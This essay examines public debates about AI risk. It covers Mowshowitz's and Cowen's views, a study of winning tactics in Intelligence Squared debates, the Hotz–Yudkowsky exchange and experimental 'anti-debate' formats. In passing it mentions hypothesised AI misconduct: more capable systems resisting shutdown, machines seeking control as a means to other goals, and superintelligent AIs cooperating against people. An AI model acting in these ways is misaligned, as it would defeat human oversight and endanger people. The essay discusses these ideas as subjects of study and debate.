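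Even without this pressure, it is hard to find out what people disagree about. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that when people argue about AI, they never know which of twenty unclear points the other person disputes. The real difference may be an assumption so obvious to one of them that they never mention it. Some people have many unrelated disagreements, and others go by a general feeling and have no settled view. Finding out takes many questions and false starts, and a debater with six minutes and an audience to win over has little reason to spend time on them. Mowshowitz does not apply this point to debates himself, but it supports his view better than anything in AI #18.

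Mowshowitz compares debate to democracy, as terrible but better than the alternatives, yet he ranks constructive discussion and written exchange above it. These views are consistent if the better options are not always available. People who distrust each other may agree to a debate but refuse anything more cooperative, and he prefers even a debate to silencing one of them.

He says it is "proven" that repeating a few messages works better than offering more arguments, but he cites no evidence. He seems never to have published the separate post he promised, so the argument remains undeveloped.

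### Cowen's alternative

Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist, was at the centre of that month's row over debating Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a presidential candidate and vaccine sceptic. Hotez had shared an article attacking Joe Rogan's podcast interview with Kennedy. According to The Daily Beast's *Here's Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr*, Rogan offered $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he would debate Kennedy with no time limit. Hotez was willing to talk to Rogan alone but ruled out a debate. A 2023 Star Tribune column accepted that anyone may decline a particular format, but argued that Kennedy's ideas were no longer obscure. Scientific American's *Debating Antivaccine Cranks Debases Science and Harms the Public* said that debate is integral to science but that Rogan was unqualified to moderate one. The economist Tyler Cowen urged people worried about AI to publish formal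 papers, taking the *Nature* editorial as proof that they had lost the argument among scientists.

In a newspaper column, *Should one publicly debate crackpots and conspiracy theorists?*, Cowen (2023) points out that rebutting a charge takes longer than making it and requires repeating some of it. He thought speakers worried about AI could list vivid disasters, while their opponents had to explain how decentralised systems and checks and balances might cope. He expected the audience "to go away worried".

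The column appeared four days after the Munk Debate, where this prediction was only half right. Most of the audience supported the resolution at the end, though slightly fewer did than at the start.

Cowen and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether a long list of points works in oral debate. Cowen worries that it does, while Mowshowitz thinks it backfires because listeners focus on the worst point. Who is right may depend on the opponent. A long list can overwhelm an opponent who tries to answer every point, but it helps one who attacks only the weakest.

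Cowen wanted people worried about AI to build formal models, submit them to peer review and test them against new data, as climate scientists do. In Marginal Revolution's *When should you debate in oral public forums?* (2023), he also supported written exchange with time lags and third-party checks, which is close to the top of Mowshowitz's ranking. He granted that some complaints about peer review were fair, but pointed out that scientific rebels such as the economist Robert Lucas had used it to persuade others.

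Mowshowitz partly agreed with Cowen. He thought it would be "highly worthwhile" for people worried about AI risk to submit more papers, argue more like economists and offer more numerical models. He thought they had once lacked the people and money for this but now had enough of both to try, and would learn something even from rejections. He considered this work less important than Cowen did.

His main doubt was about journals' standards of evidence, which he compared to court rules that exclude the best reasons for concern until hard data exist, when it is probably too late to act. He also thought that only a minority of the dangers in a recent survey of catastrophic AI risks could plausibly be modelled, and he was unsure that papers would influence policy. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Cowen's approach relies on academics influencing policy advisers, who then influence lawmakers,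 and that he could see no experiment that would show whether this would work.

The objection about data is serious because nobody could study human extinction after it happened, but it applies less to the steps that would lead to extinction. For example, a model might predict that more capable systems will resist shutdown more often, and researchers could test this on systems too weak to do much harm. Writing the model down would also force its author to state assumptions that a debater can leave vague.

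Mowshowitz had some reason to expect journals to be unreceptive. The *Nature* editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", as quoted in a reply by the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly. An editorial does not decide which papers a journal accepts, but it could discourage researchers from submitting them.

### What winning debaters do

Researchers can test Mowshowitz's claim about repetition. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed the transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared debates in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Their format and rule for picking a winner resembled the Munk Debate's, with about half an hour of discussion between the opening and closing speeches.

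The researchers picked the 20 words that most distinguished each side's opening speeches from its opponents'. In a debate on whether "Millennials don't stand a chance", one side's words included "debt" and "college", and the other's included "volunteer" and "economy". The researchers then calculated what share of each side's words in the discussion came from its own list and what share came from its opponents'.

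Debaters favoured their own material, as Mowshowitz would expect, but they used it less in the discussion than in their openings. The eventual winners cut back slightly more than the losers, though this is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 8 per cent of the time.

Winners and losers differed more clearly in how many of their opponents' words they took up. Winners took up more, counting words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. There were about ten such words per debate, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1 per cent of the time.

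Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the winner from these patterns. Their method was right in 63 per cent of debates, or 65 per cent when it used only the most informative measures, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. How much each side talked did not help predict the winner.

These results count against the idea that repetition wins debates, but they don't refute it. The researchers counted words, and a speaker can use an opponent's word to get back to a prepared message. The side with the better case may also find it easier to answer objections, so it might have won because of its case rather than its engagement. The audience voted right after the debate, and if repetition mainly helps people remember an argument, its advantage might appear only days later.

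Winning a debate is also different from finding the truth. The researchers and their helpers read a sample of 50 of the words that one side had picked up from the other. Opponents were challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in only 7. Four cases were unclear, and in the other 13 the speakers were not really discussing the same idea. So debaters do engage with each other, but mostly to challenge points, which fits Mowshowitz's complaint that debates are bad at revealing agreement.

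Mowshowitz advises the pro side to rehearse. Based on the study, Tegmark and Bengio might have gained more from practising replies to LeCun and Mitchell than from polishing their own points.

### Hotz and Yudkowsky

In August 2023, Yudkowsky debated the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz for ninety minutes, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Mowshowitz watched this one and judged it more kindly than the Munk Debate. In *AI #25* (2023), he says both men argued in good faith and the first half went well, but complains that the debate had "too much breadth and not enough depth".

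Mowshowitz explains the complaint in his longer notes. Yudkowsky had standard answers to most objections, and Hotz usually challenged an answer once and then changed the subject, even when he could have pressed further. This differs from the failure Mowshowitz describes in AI #18, because Hotz raised too many points instead of repeating a few. In both cases, the speakers move on from questions before settling them.

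Miessler (2023), another viewer, complains in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that such debates never isolate the disagreement. He wants a rule requiring speakers to identify a disagreement, state their positions on it, hear a rebuttal and decide whether they have resolved it before moving on.

Hotz was happier with the result. Writing the next day as geohot (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he was glad that they had "reached an empirical point of disagreement", which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each of the two players in this game does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky expected AIs to solve this problem and act together against people, while Hotz expected them to fight each other.

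Hotz was 99 per cent sure that complex systems with limited time could not solve the prisoner's dilemma. He knew that Yudkowsky's research institute had shown that idealised programs could cooperate if they could read each other's code. But he doubted that practical AIs could prove such things about each other, and said that his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

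So an oral debate can uncover a specific disagreement, though in this one the subject came up only after about 50 minutes, and Hotz didn't identify it as the crux until 84 minutes in. Mowshowitz thought this part went badly because Hotz had not had a chance to prepare. He also thought Yudkowsky's case did not depend on this disagreement, since AIs that fought each other over resources would still leave a future without people. Settling it might not have changed either debater's conclusion.

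Readers of Mowshowitz's notes took the question further in writing. One asked for a method of cooperation that worked in practice, and another supplied papers, including one on programs with limited computing power. The first reader then realised the request was too loose. A program that always betrays can never be exploited, so a useful method must do more than avoid exploitation. A third doubted that the methods would work unless a program could be sure that the code it had read was the code its opponent was running. The readers did not settle the matter either, but they had time to look up research and correct their questions, which is a good reason to rank written exchange above talk alone.

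### Changing the format

Others have tried to improve oral debate by changing its incentives. Nathan Young, who tests debate formats, argues in *Debate experiments* (2025) that debaters don't admit mistakes because they care too much about how they look to the audience. At The Curve, an AI conference, he moderated two debates more firmly than usual and let each speaker control the discussion for blocks of time. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo debated the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. Young thought the results were "okay but not great".

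In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Ball faced each other in a format that changed more. Liv Boeree, a podcaster and former poker champion, calls it an "anti-debate". The question was whether governments should step in to regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and the heads of technology companies. After a period of ordinary debate, each speaker had to:

- put the other's case in its strongest form;
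- look for weaknesses in their own case;
- search with the other for a position that combined their views, or for a new solution.

These tasks address the incentives that worry Mowshowitz. In an ordinary debate, a speaker who admits a weakness gives the opponent an advantage, but here both speakers have to admit one. Stating the other side's case also makes it harder to ignore. If the Toronto debate had required LeCun to present Bengio's case, he could not have skipped the argument that machines might seek control as a means to other goals.

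The format still relies on the speakers' sincerity, since a debater can present a feeble version of the opposing case or admit only trivial weaknesses. Boeree, who describes the format as experimental, asked viewers what they thought of it, but also which speaker they had found more compelling, so it is still partly a contest. A better test would be to have each speaker write down their opponent's position before and after the debate, and let the opponent judge whether the second version was more accurate.
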